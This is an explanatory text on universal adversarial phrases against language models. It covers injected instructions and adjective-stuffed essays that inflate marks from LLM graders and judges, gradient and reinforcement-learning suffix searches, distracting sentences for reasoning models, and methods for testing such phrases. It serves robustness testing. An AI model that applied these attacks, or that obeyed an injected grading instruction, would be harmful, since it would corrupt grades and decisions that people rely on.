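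Students may not need an automated search to fool an essay grader. In *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) imitated students who share their experience with a grader for Brazil's university entrance exam. They trained a simple linear model on 72 features of graded essays, as a surrogate that anyone can read, and looked at which features it rewarded most. This model was about as accurate as the neural graders on several of the exam's criteria. Adverbs ranked high, so they wrote fixed essays full of adverbs and adjectives. An essay that only repeated a generic conclusion received 800 out of 1,000 from a BERT grader and 560 from a grader based on Phi-3, a model with 14 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash resisted repetition but gave 640 to a short list of adjectives.

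More recent attacks on graders mostly use instructions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, tested seven open models as graders of short answers. A fixed instruction to play a role in which the answer is correct succeeded more often than suffixes optimised token by token. But the researchers attached the instruction to the complete grading request, which a student could do only if the answer came last in that request.

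Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, let the attacker add text only to the student's answer. They built graders on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, and used 30 questions, some of them essay tasks, with 100 real student answers each. The attacker had to use the same text for every question. On average, the mark rose for 56.9% of the answers. Claude was the most resistant, with higher marks for fewer than 10% of answers when the added text was an instruction. It was still vulnerable to a text containing 32 invented examples of answers with full marks, but such a text can be far longer than the answer and is too long to call a phrase.

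Li and colleagues also tried to improve an instruction using only the grader's marks. Another language model proposed a wording, the grader marked 20 answers produced with it, and the best wording so far went into the next round. The results were weaker and less consistent than those of instructions written by hand. They attribute this to the model having no information about why an attempt failed. Greedy search also uses only scores, but it can work without that information because it compares thousands of candidates and keeps whichever scores highest.

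## One phrase against a model that performs many tasks

Each classifier that Wallace and colleagues attacked in 2019 could perform only one task, so a phrase that fooled a film review classifier affected only the classification of film reviews. A general language model's task is set by the prompt, so one developer can use it to sort news items while another uses the same weights to screen patents.

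Write F(q, x) for the model's answer to a question q about a text x. A phrase p found on one question also works on another question, q′, if, for most texts x′ that the model judges correctly under q′,

F(q′, x′ + p) ≠ F(q′, x′)

An attacker who can't send test queries to an application could then write their own question, search for a phrase on the same model, and use the phrase on the application.

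For every new question, the tester has to check again whether the added words change the correct answer. Words that can't affect whether a text is about sports may still affect whether a review is favorable. Liu and colleagues left film reviews out of their totals for this reason, although one suffix reversed Jev's decision on 13 of 30 held-out reviews.

A tester can look for a phrase that works on several tasks by searching on a mixture of tasks, or by searching on one task and trying the resulting phrase on others.

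### From a soft phrase to words

Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, searched for one phrase using a mixture of five tasks, with 32 examples at each step. To use small language models as classifiers, they put the phrase after the text, added "The answer is:", and compared the probabilities of the label words, such as "yes" and "no".

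The search doesn't swap whole words. For each position k in the phrase, it keeps a score W for every token v in the vocabulary and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

P(k, v) = exp((W(k, v) + g(k, v)) / τ) / Σᵤ exp((W(k, u) + g(k, u)) / τ)

Here g is random noise and τ is a number called the temperature. The model then receives a "soft" token, which is the weighted average of all the token embeddings:

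δₖ = Σᵥ P(k, v) · eᵥ

A small change in the scores moves this average slightly, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as with an image. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name. Each token's chance of having the highest noisy score equals its weight without the noise. The search therefore keeps trying different tokens instead of settling on one early. At the end, the attacker drops the noise and takes the token with the highest score at each position.

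The invented embeddings used earlier were (3, 1) for "green", (1, −1) for "table" and (2, 0) for "Tuesday". With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the soft token is (2.3, 0.3), which isn't the embedding of any word. The final phrase contains "green" instead, and the model may react differently to that than to the soft token.

Lowering the temperature narrows this gap. At τ = 0.1, the weight of "green" would rise from 0.6 to 0.999. Soor and colleagues lowered τ only from 1.0 to 0.9, which raises the weight to about 0.63. The gap can also narrow if the scores move apart during the search, but a bonus for evenly spread weights counteracts this. The final phrases may therefore be weaker than the soft phrases.

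They also gave label words, non-English characters and control symbols a score of minus infinity, so the search could never choose them. Without this rule, the phrase could contain the wrong answer.

### Rewards instead of gradients

*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025), a companion study by the same researchers, describes a search that doesn't need gradients from the model. It uses reinforcement learning, which tries actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. The attacker keeps a *policy* π, here a table of probabilities for every token at every position. In each of 200 rounds, the attacker draws phrases from the policy, adds them to texts, and computes a reward R that increases as the model's support for the correct label decreases.

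The search compares each reward with a running average b of earlier rewards:

A = R − b

It then changes the policy to increase the average of

(π_new(phrase) / π_old(phrase)) · A

If the average reward so far is 1.2 and a phrase has a reward of 1.5, A is +0.3, and the search makes that phrase's tokens more likely at their positions. If another phrase has a reward of 0.9, its tokens become less likely. The search computes gradients only through the attacker's own table, so the method, called proximal policy optimization, could work with black-box access if the service returns probabilities.

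Because the search doesn't use the model's weights, it gets only a single reward for each phrase. That reward doesn't show which tokens helped, so the search needs many samples. The policy also samples the token for each position separately, so it can learn that "green" is good in first place and "table" in second, but not that "table" is good only after "green".

### What calibration corrects

A language model may favor "yes" over "no" before it has read any text. To separate this preference from the effect of the text, both studies measure how likely a label word s is after "The answer is:" alone. For a text x and phrase p, the calibrated loss of that word is

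−log P(s | x, p, "The answer is:") + log P(s | "The answer is:")

This equals −log of the ratio between the two probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 60% both with and without the text, the ratio is 1 and the loss is 0, because the text did not make "yes" more likely. If the probability without the text is 20% instead, the ratio is 3 and the loss is about −1.1. When a label has several spellings, such as "yes" and "Yes.", the studies add up their ratios before taking the logarithm.

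Calibration affects the search less than its prominence in both titles implies. The second term doesn't contain the phrase p, so when each label has one spelling, the correction is the same for every candidate phrase and can't change their ranking. When a label has several spellings, the correction gives more weight to those the model rarely produces by itself. It also doesn't apply to accuracy in the reinforcement learning study, where the predicted label is the most probable one.

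Calibration helps in comparing a model's confidence across labels. But Soor and colleagues treat a fall in calibrated confidence as a sign of success in one passage and a rise as a sign of success in another, so their accuracy figures are easier to interpret than their confidence figures.

### Accuracy losses on five tasks

Both studies used Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B, which have between one and two billion parameters and are tiny by current standards. These results are for phrases both found and tested on Qwen. The losses are in percentage points, for phrases of 4, 6 and 10 tokens.

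| Task | Accuracy before, soft phrase | Points lost | Accuracy before, reinforcement learning | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91% | 17.2, 16.4, 11.7 | 89% | 14, 9, 21 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 83% | 5.5, 0.8, 1.6 | 83% | 22, 21, 24 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 77% | 28.1, 14.8, 24.2 | 74% | 46, 50, 43 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 74% | 16.4, 12.5, 10.9 | 70% | 11, 14, 19 |
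| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 64% | 6.3, 5.5, 4.7 | 65% | 4, 6, 0 |

A single four-token phrase therefore lowered accuracy on all five tasks in both studies, by 4 to 46 points. The smallest losses may be noise. Every loss in the soft phrase column is a whole multiple of 1/128, which suggests that Soor and colleagues tested 128 examples per task. If so, each example accounts for about 0.8 points, and the 4.7-point loss on physical reasoning amounts to six examples.

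Soft phrases of ten tokens did less harm than those of four on every task. A longer phrase gives the attacker more options, so the search probably failed to find the most harmful ten-token phrases. A tester who sees the effect shrink as phrases get longer has reason to suspect the same problem.

The largest losses also need careful interpretation. On the paraphrase task, phrases of all three lengths found on Qwen had exactly the same effect on Phi-1.5, lowering its accuracy from 73% to about 28%. The two figures add up to roughly 100%, as they would if Phi had answered "yes" to every pair before the attack and "no" to every pair afterwards. If so, the phrases only changed which answer Phi always gave, and it had no skill at the task to lose. Reporting how often Phi gives each label, with and without the phrases, would show whether this happened.

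Soor and colleagues repeated the test with four solved examples in the prompt and concluded that the examples partly protect the model. The examples did reduce the damage in most cases on the two models not used in the search, but Qwen's losses grew. With a four-token phrase, they rose to 29.8, 17.9, 37.3, 29.8 and 8.3 points on the five tasks. The losses for film reviews and yes-or-no questions are identical at all three phrase lengths, so one of the two rows may be a copying error, but the losses on the other three tasks also grew.

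Both studies report that their method beats the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues, but the comparison is weak. On the paraphrase task, with the same model and phrase length, the older search lowered accuracy by 3 points in one study and 21 in the other. On physical reasoning it lowered accuracy by 2 and 16 points, and the 16-point drop is larger than the new method achieved. Soor and colleagues also describe the older search as moving to the nearest token, the variant that did far worse in the replication by Arockiaraj and colleagues.

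The searches mixed examples from these tasks, so the results show that one phrase can work on several tasks included in the search, but not whether it would work on tasks left out of the search.

### One suffix per question on Jev

Liu and colleagues tested that on Jev, whose input keeps the developer's question separate from the text to be judged. The attacker can add words only to the text. Each of the nine datasets had its own yes-or-no question, and the correct answer was always "yes".

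Overall, one shared suffix per dataset reversed 43% of the held-out decisions, while separate searches succeeded on 32% of their documents. The results vary widely between datasets:

| Texts | Question | Average length in tokens | Reversed by separate searches | Reversed by one shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | Does it ask about people? | 15 | 65% | 57% |
| News items | Is it about sports? | 50 | 30% | 10% |
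| Encyclopedia entries | Is it about a company? | 66 | 5% | 63% |
| Questions from a public forum | Is it about sports? | 86 | 45% | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | Is it about chemistry or metallurgy? | 109 | 30% | 67% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | Is it about computer science? | 261 | 40% | 10% |
| Newsgroup posts | Is it about space or astronomy? | 283 | 55% | 42% |
| Court decisions | Does it concern the ban on torture? | 2,163 | 15% | 57% |
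| Full scientific papers | Is it about computer science? | 2,831 | 5% | 50% |

The shared suffix did better than suffixes made for individual texts on four datasets and worse on five. On full papers, the shared suffix reversed 15 of 30 decisions, while separate searches for each paper succeeded on 1 of 20. Effective suffixes evidently exist for many of these papers, but the separate searches failed to find them.

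A likely reason for the difference is that a shared search could try up to 5,000 suffixes, while a separate one could try only 2,000. The average probability of "no" passed 50% in seven of the nine shared searches, and all seven tried more than 2,000 suffixes before finishing. The success rate of the separate searches was still rising when they reached their limit, so 32% is the least they could have achieved with more attempts.

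Over all nine datasets, the separate searches cost about $25 in total and the shared ones about $27. For similar money, the attacker gets either 58 suffixes that each suit one document or nine that work on many documents not used in the search.

The two rates were also measured with different tests. A held-out decision counted as reversed only if the model gave the wrong answer to most of ten new queries, whereas a separate search counted as a success once it passed the search's own retests. When Liu and colleagues sent ten new queries for each of the 58 successes, the model still gave the wrong answer at least six times for 50 of them. By that stricter standard, the separate searches succeeded on 28% of their documents.

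### From one question to another

To test transfer between tasks, Liu and colleagues took the suffix from each dataset and added it to 20 held-out documents from each of the other eight. This made 72 pairs of a suffix and another dataset. On average, a suffix reversed 18% of the decisions. The rate was at least 20% in 21 pairs and at least 50% in 11.

The suffix found by searching on full scientific papers reversed 90% to 100% of the decisions on news items, encyclopedia entries, patent abstracts, paper abstracts and newsgroup posts, and 45% of those on court rulings. It contains no word that names the subject of any of these questions. This suffix accounts for more than a third of all transfer, and the remaining 64 pairs average at most about 13%. A typical suffix therefore transfers poorly, but an attacker can try several and needs only one that transfers well.

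The table shows that on news items and paper abstracts, suffixes found on those same datasets reversed only 10% of Jev's decisions, so a tester might have called it fairly robust on both. But the suffix found on full papers reversed at least 90% on each. A failed search on one task is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe on that task, and a tester should also try the strongest phrases from other tasks.

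These tasks are less varied than their subjects suggest. The questions about paper abstracts and full papers are almost the same, so transfer between them mostly tests whether a suffix still works when the document length changes. More importantly, every question has the same form and the same correct answer, so a suffix only has to turn "yes" into "no". Sorting texts into ten topics or grading them would be a harder test of transfer.

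The suffixes' effect on Jev depended on the form of the question. Each request also asked the same thing as a choice between two named options, "yes" and "no", instead of as a statement to confirm or deny. In this form, the suffixes reversed none of 150 held-out decisions on five of the datasets and 34 of 114 on the other four. Changing the form doesn't remove the weakness, though, because new searches aimed at the choice question, on encyclopedia entries and patents, found suffixes that reversed 22 of 60 decisions.

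### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

A model that solves problems has no fixed list of labels, so a phrase has to disrupt the solution rather than push every answer towards the same label. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that do this when added to any mathematics problem. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

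DeepSeek R1's long chains of reasoning make each query slow and expensive, so the researchers first attacked DeepSeek V3, a model from the same family that doesn't reason at length. They took 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 already got wrong. For each of the remaining 1,618, GPT-4o proposed words to put before or after the problem, V3 tried to solve the result, and another model checked the answer. GPT-4o could revise its proposal up to 20 times. The added words fooled V3 on 574 problems (35%), and 114 of the altered problems also fooled R1.

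The researchers then read the 114 by hand. Only about 60% kept the original meaning, even though GPT-4o had instructions to preserve it and to criticize its own changes. In about 80% of those, R1's answer was wrong. That leaves roughly 55 real errors, so the automatic count overstated the attack's success by about a factor of two.

Each of these additions was made for a particular problem. To get universal ones, the researchers chose three sentences that didn't depend on the problem: a piece of general advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting that the answer might be near a certain number. They added each sentence to 225 problems from nine sources and ran the models several times.

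R1's error rate was 1.5% with nothing added. At least one of the three sentences misled it 4.5% of the time, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that irrelevant sentences triple the errors. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the figures were about 2.8% and 8.0%.

That comparison gives the attack three chances to cause an error and the original problem only one. If errors fell at random, three runs of the unchanged problem would produce at least one error on

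1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%

of problems for R1, and on 8.2% for the smaller model. These are almost exactly the rates reported for the attack. Real errors cluster on the hardest problems, so three unchanged runs would probably produce fewer, and part of the effect may be genuine. The combined figures can't show how large that part is.

The results for single sentences are a fairer guide, since each had one chance:

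| Added sentence | Error rate, R1 | Error rate, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 times the original | 1.94 times |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Question suggesting an answer | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |

The sentence about cats, which gave the paper its title, had no measurable effect on R1. The most effective sentence doubled R1's error rate to about 3%, or roughly seven of the 225 problems instead of three or four. It is also the most relevant of the three to the problems, because it is a question that suggests a wrong answer. In one example, R1 had correctly found that the side of a triangle was 61. With the question added, it wrote seven times as many tokens, ran into contradictions, and settled on the suggested number.

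Longer answers are a cost in themselves, because users pay for every token. With a sentence added, R1's answer was more than twice as long as before in 16.2% of cases, compared with 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% for its smaller o3-mini. But answer length also varies between runs of an unchanged problem, and Rajeev and colleagues don't report how much.

Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* describes a later version of the study that used 1,000 school problems and more models. In it, some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. A model that rarely made mistakes before can still answer most problems correctly after such an increase, so the error rates matter more than the percentage increase.

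### Newer reasoning models

Researchers have since tested newer models with other kinds of distraction. In an example from *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's o3 tries to solve a problem using numbers from irrelevant sentences in the text.

*Seirênes* (2026) describes a small model trained to write misleading hints, which also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. A typical hint starts with a valid step and then adds a false one, such as canceling a variable that may be zero. Each hint is written for one problem, so the attack isn't universal. A false step in a proof is also much harder to ignore than an irrelevant remark about cats.

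*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested what happens when the reasoning given to a model already contains an arithmetic error. GPT-5.2 lost only 7% of its accuracy, while smaller models lost much more. The older GPT-4o mini often carried the wrong number through to its answer.

None of these tests adds the same sentence to every problem, so they don't show whether a fixed sentence still raises the error rate of current reasoning models. A simple test would run a large set of problems unchanged, with one fixed sentence added, and with a neutral sentence of the same length added, using the same number of runs for each version. At error rates of 1% or 2%, the set would need thousands of problems, because doubling the error rate on 225 problems would add only three or four wrong answers.

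## Checking that the phrase is universal

A phrase's score on the inputs used in the search usually overstates how well it works on other inputs, because the search selected it for doing well on those inputs. A tester therefore needs to try the phrase separately on inputs the search didn't use. This takes far less computation than the search, since it involves a handful of phrases instead of thousands.

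### The test, step by step

1. Before the search, divide the inputs into search inputs and held-out inputs, with no overlap.
2. Run the model on the held-out inputs with nothing added. Record its accuracy for each label and note which inputs it gets right. For a grader, record the marks.
3. Add the phrase, unchanged, to every held-out input and run the model again.
4. Do the same with a random phrase and a neutral phrase of equal length.
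5. Report N, the fooling rate for each phrase, and a confidence interval for each rate.

Related texts belong in the same set, so dividing the texts at random isn't always enough. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* used 16 summaries of each article and divided them by article, with a fifth of the articles for the search and the rest for the test. If it had divided the summaries at random, the same articles would have appeared in both sets.

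Which inputs count depends on how the model performs on them without the phrase. Liu and colleagues kept only documents for which Jev gave the correct answer a probability of at least 80%. Their fooling rates therefore apply only to confident decisions. Borderline decisions are presumably easier to reverse, so the rate for all correct decisions would probably be higher.

In the third step, "unchanged" includes the spacing, the punctuation and the developer's prompt. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, attacked classifiers that fill a blank in a template such as "It was ___" with a word that stands for a label. They tried four templates for each task. On news items, their attack succeeded on 44% of inputs on average, but the results varied by about 38 points around that average, so a test with one template would be weak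 evidence about the others.

### What to compare the phrase with

Comparing results only with and without the phrase doesn't show how much of the damage random words would also cause. When Xu, Chen and colleagues added five random words to film reviews, 33% of the correct predictions changed, compared with 63% for five words found by search.

Both figures are too high for a single phrase, because each attack could try three phrases and counted as a success if any of them changed the label. The average rate for one random phrase must be between 11% and 33%. A tester who wants to know whether one phrase is universal needs to report each phrase's results separately. Testing several random phrases is still better than testing one, because a single random phrase may be unusually harmful or harmless.

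Adding a neutral phrase shows how much ordinary irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes such a test, in which phrases without content were added to the questions for a question-answering model with an accuracy of 33.5%. Four phrases built from words that strongly influenced the model lowered its accuracy to 3.3% when combined, while phrases built from words with little influence lowered it to 27.1%. Most of the drop therefore depended on the choice of words, but even the less influential words reduced the model's correct answers by about a fifth.

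Equal length matters because a longer addition can disturb a model more. The neutral note that Liu and colleagues added to documents has only four words, while their suffixes have 10 to 27 tokens. They also tried a closer match, each suffix with its words in random order, and these shuffled suffixes reversed none of the 264 decisions. But shuffling doesn't always make a phrase harmless. In one of the attacks on reading comprehension by Wallace and colleagues, shuffling the words around the planted answer lowered the success rate only from 34.4% to 27.8%. A shuffled phrase therefore tests whether word order matters, and it can't replace the random phrase.

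### How certain the rate is

Suppose a tester has 120 held-out inputs and the model is right on 100 of them. A three-word phrase makes 40 of those 100 predictions wrong, so the fooling rate is 40%. With other inputs from the same source, the result might have been 35% or 46%. A 95% confidence interval shows how large such differences could be. If the tester repeated the experiment many times with new inputs and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

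One good formula for a rate p measured on n inputs is the Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.40 and n = 100, this gives

( 0.419 ± 0.098 ) / 1.038

or 31% to 50%. The tester can then report "N = 3, fooling rate 40% (40 of 100), 95% interval 31% to 50%". Note that n is 100 and not 120, because the fooling rate leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong.

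If a random phrase fools the model on 5 of the same 100 inputs, its interval is 2% to 11%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If a neutral phrase fools the model on none of the inputs, its interval is 0% to 3.7%, so the result doesn't prove that its true rate is zero.

Liu and colleagues report an interval of 37% to 49% for their 114 reversals in 264 decisions. The intervals for single datasets are much wider. Their suffix for news items reversed 3 of 30 decisions, for which the formula gives 3% to 26%. Their suffix for patents reversed 20 of 30, for which it gives 49% to 81%. The patent suffix clearly worked better, but 30 documents are too few to rank suffixes with similar rates.

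The formula assumes that the inputs are independent, but sixteen summaries of one article are not, and treating them as if they were makes the interval too narrow. The interval also applies only to the phrase tested. Another search might find a stronger or weaker phrase, so a tester who wants to draw conclusions about the model should repeat the search and report every result.

For a model that grades text, the tester can find the rise in each input's mark by subtracting its mark without the phrase from its mark with the phrase. The 95% confidence interval for the average rise is the average ± 1.96 · s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual rises and n is the number of inputs.

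### Four meanings of "universal"

Researchers call a phrase universal if it works on the inputs of one dataset, but readers may also take the word to mean that the phrase works in every position, on other models or on other tasks. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence. The phrase from the speaking test worked on new speakers and in every position that Raina and colleagues tried, but it had little effect on graders of a different design. The Jev suffixes reversed 43% of decisions on their own datasets but only 18% on average when Liu and colleagues moved them to other tasks.

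Even the first claim covers only texts from the same source. Raina and colleagues found their phrase on one section of a business English test. It raised the average mark by only about half as much on a general English test with different topics, and on another section with a different form of question. Each section has its own grader, so switching sections probably changed the model as well as the questions.

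*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that phrases found on one collection of film reviews lowered accuracy by 18 to 34 points on another, but the classifier had also been retrained for the new collection. To learn whether the new reviews or the retraining weakened a phrase, a tester has to test each change separately.

### Start, middle or end

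In the speaking test, the six-word phrase raised the average mark most at the end of the answer, where the search had placed it. It still produced 76% of that gain in the middle (a mark of 4.13) and 70% at the start (4.08).

Results for reading comprehension are less regular. Wallace and colleagues optimised their phrases for the start of the paragraph and then moved them to the end. These are the shares of questions on which the model gave exactly the planted answer:

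| Type of question | Phrase at the start | Phrase at the end | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 37.4% | +5.8 |
| Who | 34.4% | 13.5% | −20.9 |
| When | 39.4% | 13.9% | −25.5 |
| Where | 42.9% | 31.6% | −11.3 |

The phrase for "why" questions worked better at the end, although the search had never tried it there. Two of the other phrases lost more than half their effect.

An attacker who doesn't know where the phrase will end up can include several positions in the search. Xu and colleagues tested this on classifiers that fill in a blank. They compared phrases made for one position, either before or after the blank, with phrases from a search that mixed both positions. Averaged over six tasks, the mixed search lowered the success rate from 36% to 29% for three-word phrases, but only from 50% to 48% for five-word phrases.

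If a phrase stops working when it is moved to a new position, that position may still be vulnerable, because a new search there might find a phrase that works. The tester should therefore search in every position where an attacker could add text, instead of only moving a finished phrase.

### From one model to another

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues tested whether words found by attacking two sentence-pair models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, would also fool a third. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, the words cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to an average of 0.6%, as low as on the two models used in the search. But the third model was a version of Decomposable Attention with different embeddings, trained on the same data, so the test showed transfer only to a closely related model.

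Raina and colleagues had ten copies of their speaking-test grader, which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They used one copy to search for the phrase, and it worked on all ten.

Transfer was weaker in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues first searched for phrases using one copy of a model called BiDAF. They then used two copies with different random starts, hoping to find phrases that depended less on the details of any one copy. They tested both sets of phrases on QANet, which has a different design, and on two variants of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that also reads characters.

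Each cell below gives the success rates, in percent, of the planted answer alone, the phrase found on one copy, and the phrase found on two copies.

| Type of question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8, 48.3, 34.4 | 14.5, 21.9, 28.9 | 1.0, 4.2, 7.3 | 10.4, 15.4, 33.5 |
| When | 28.6, 44.0, 39.4 | 19.2, 20.8, 25.1 | 26.5, 31.4, 24.8 | 7.7, 18.0, 18.4 |
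| Where | 16.9, 46.7, 42.9 | 5.4, 9.4, 14.4 | 0.6, 5.9, 30.7 | 0.2, 9.4, 8.4 |

Searching on two copies improved seven of the nine results on other models and raised their average from 15% to 21%, but it lowered the average on the original BiDAF from 46% to 39%. For "why" questions, both searches found the same phrase. That phrase succeeded on 31.6% of questions with BiDAF and 49.7% with the ELMo variant, so a phrase can work better on a model that wasn't used in the search.

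The planted answer alone is an important control when testing for transfer. On "when" questions, the phrase from one copy fooled QANet 20.8% of the time, but the planted answer alone succeeded 19.2% of the time, so the words around it added almost nothing.

Some of the surrounding words made the phrases less effective on other models. Removing any single word or punctuation mark from a phrase made it less effective on BiDAF, but shortening a phrase for "why" questions raised its success rate on the ELMo variant from 49.7% to 72.9%. Wallace and colleagues take this as evidence that the phrases *overfit* BiDAF, meaning that they depend on peculiarities of that model. But they chose what to remove by querying the ELMo variant, so the higher figure no longer measures pure transfer.

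Overfitting may also explain some of the uneven transfer between language models used as judges. The researchers behind *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* built a phrase word by word on FlanT5-xl and tried each length on three larger judges. These are the average scores for the overall quality of dialogue responses, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Words added | FlanT5-xl | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
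| 0 | 2.93 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 3.14 | 2.62 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 3.61 | 3.40 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 2.36 | 3.09 | 1.61 |

Every added word raised the score on FlanT5-xl. On GPT-3.5, the first three words together raised the score by a full point, but the fourth dropped it below its starting value. The researchers suggest that longer phrases may begin to overfit the surrogate.

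The effect of a phrase depends on the model and the quality being scored, as well as on the phrase's length. On news summaries, Llama 2's average score was highest with all four words, at 4.44 compared with 3.74 without a phrase. The same four words lowered the scores from GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The phrase for overall dialogue quality barely changed Mistral's scores, but a single word found for continuity raised its continuity score from 2.01 to 3.30. A tester should therefore try every length of a phrase on the target model, and shouldn't generalise from one quality to another.

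Two results for classifiers are also mixed. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, phrases found on an LSTM lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14 to 51 percentage points. When Xu and colleagues moved their five-word phrases from RoBERTa-based classifiers to BERT-based ones, the average success rate fell only from 50% to 41%, but on one set of film reviews it fell from 44% to 19%. They don't report results for random phrases on BERT, so random phrases might produce some of the remaining effect too.

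*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open chat models.

A phrase that transfers poorly is limited, but the target model may still be vulnerable to other phrases. In the judge study, searching directly on Llama 2 produced phrases at least as effective as the transferred ones. A direct search is therefore the stronger test if the tester has access to the target model.

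### How a test can mislead

If adding a phrase changes the correct answer, a model that correctly changes its answer will be counted as fooled. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) reports that in fact checking, universal phrases often reverse the meaning of the claim.

People can detect this fault by labeling the attacked texts without seeing the model's answers. If they find that the phrase changed the correct answer for 15 of the 40 texts in the invented example, and the model's new answers to those 15 are right, only 25 real errors remain. Atanasova and colleagues reduced the problem during the search by using a second model to favor phrases that left the new claim consistent with the original.

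If the model's input limit cuts off the suffix, the fooling rate drops to zero for texts above a certain length, and the outputs match those for the clean texts. Liu and colleagues avoided this by cutting papers and court decisions to at most 12,000 characters before adding the suffix. Their results for "full" papers therefore include shortened versions of any papers over that limit.

A search with too few inputs can produce a phrase that works well only on those inputs. Such a phrase has a high fooling rate on the search inputs and a much lower one on the held-out inputs. If a new search with more inputs narrows the gap, the first search had too few. A tester can also hide this fault by trying many phrases on the held-out inputs and reporting the best. Those inputs are then part of the search, so the chosen phrase needs to be tested on a fresh set.

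An average over all labels can hide a label that the phrase doesn't affect. Suppose half of the correctly classified reviews are positive, and a phrase makes the model label 80% of these as negative but changes none of its predictions for the negative ones. The overall fooling rate is 40%, which is far from the rate for either group. Overall accuracy can hide even more of the phrase's effect, because a phrase that pushes every prediction towards "negative" also corrects some negative reviews that the model had called positive. Separate results for each label reveal both problems.

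Random variation in a model's outputs can look like a successful attack. When Liu and colleagues sent Jev the same attacked email several times, the probabilities varied with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points. If the average probability of the wrong answer is 48%, more than a quarter of single queries will put it above 50%. Requiring the wrong answer to win a majority of ten queries reduces these false successes to about 4%, assuming the variation follows a bell curve.

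A tester can detect the fault by querying the clean inputs as many times as the attacked ones and checking whether some of their answers change too. Jev passed this check, since none of the 264 clean documents got a wrong answer in most of its ten queries. Repeating the whole test with the suffixes gave 122 reversals instead of 114, a difference of only 3 percentage points.

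## Why the same words move so many inputs

A tester who knows why a phrase works can predict which other phrases will work and what might remove the weakness. The training data may have linked the words to a label, or the words may fit a shortcut the model has learned. The words may also be unlike anything the model was trained on, or the model may be reacting to one exact sequence of words. Several of these explanations can be true of the same phrase.

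### Words that the training data links to a label

Wallace and colleagues attacked inference models trained on pairs of sentences, and crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers used similar strategies to write each kind of sentence. To contradict a caption, they often used words like "nobody" or "sleeping". For a sentence that might be true, they tended to invent a detail, such as a purpose or a superlative.

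Such patterns are called *dataset artifacts* because they come from how people made the data, not from the task. A simple classifier labeled 67% of the pairs correctly from the second sentence alone, even though the correct label depends on whether that sentence follows from the first. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 34%.

*Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, measures how strongly a word goes with a label:

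PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / ( P(word) · P(label) ) ]

P(word, label) is the share of training sentences that contain the word and have the label. If the word and the label are independent, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0.

Suppose a training set has 30,000 sentences, 10,000 for each of three labels. The word "nobody" occurs in 300 of them, and 270 of those are labeled "contradicts". The ratio is 0.009 / (0.01 × 0.333) = 2.7, and its natural logarithm is 0.99. The highest possible value with three equally common labels is log 3, or 1.10.

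A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, would reach this maximum, even though the pattern may be a coincidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to the count of every word with every label. If the other 30 sentences with "nobody" are split evenly, its counts become 370, 115 and 115, and its PMI falls to 0.62. The rare word's counts become 103, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to 0.02.

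Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in the second sentences by PMI and looked up the words their search had found, ten for each target label:

| Label the words push towards | Words in the top 5% by PMI | Percentiles of the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts | 10 of 10 | none |
| Neither | 8 of 10 | 27 and 75 |
| Follows | 5 of 10 | 22 to 85 |

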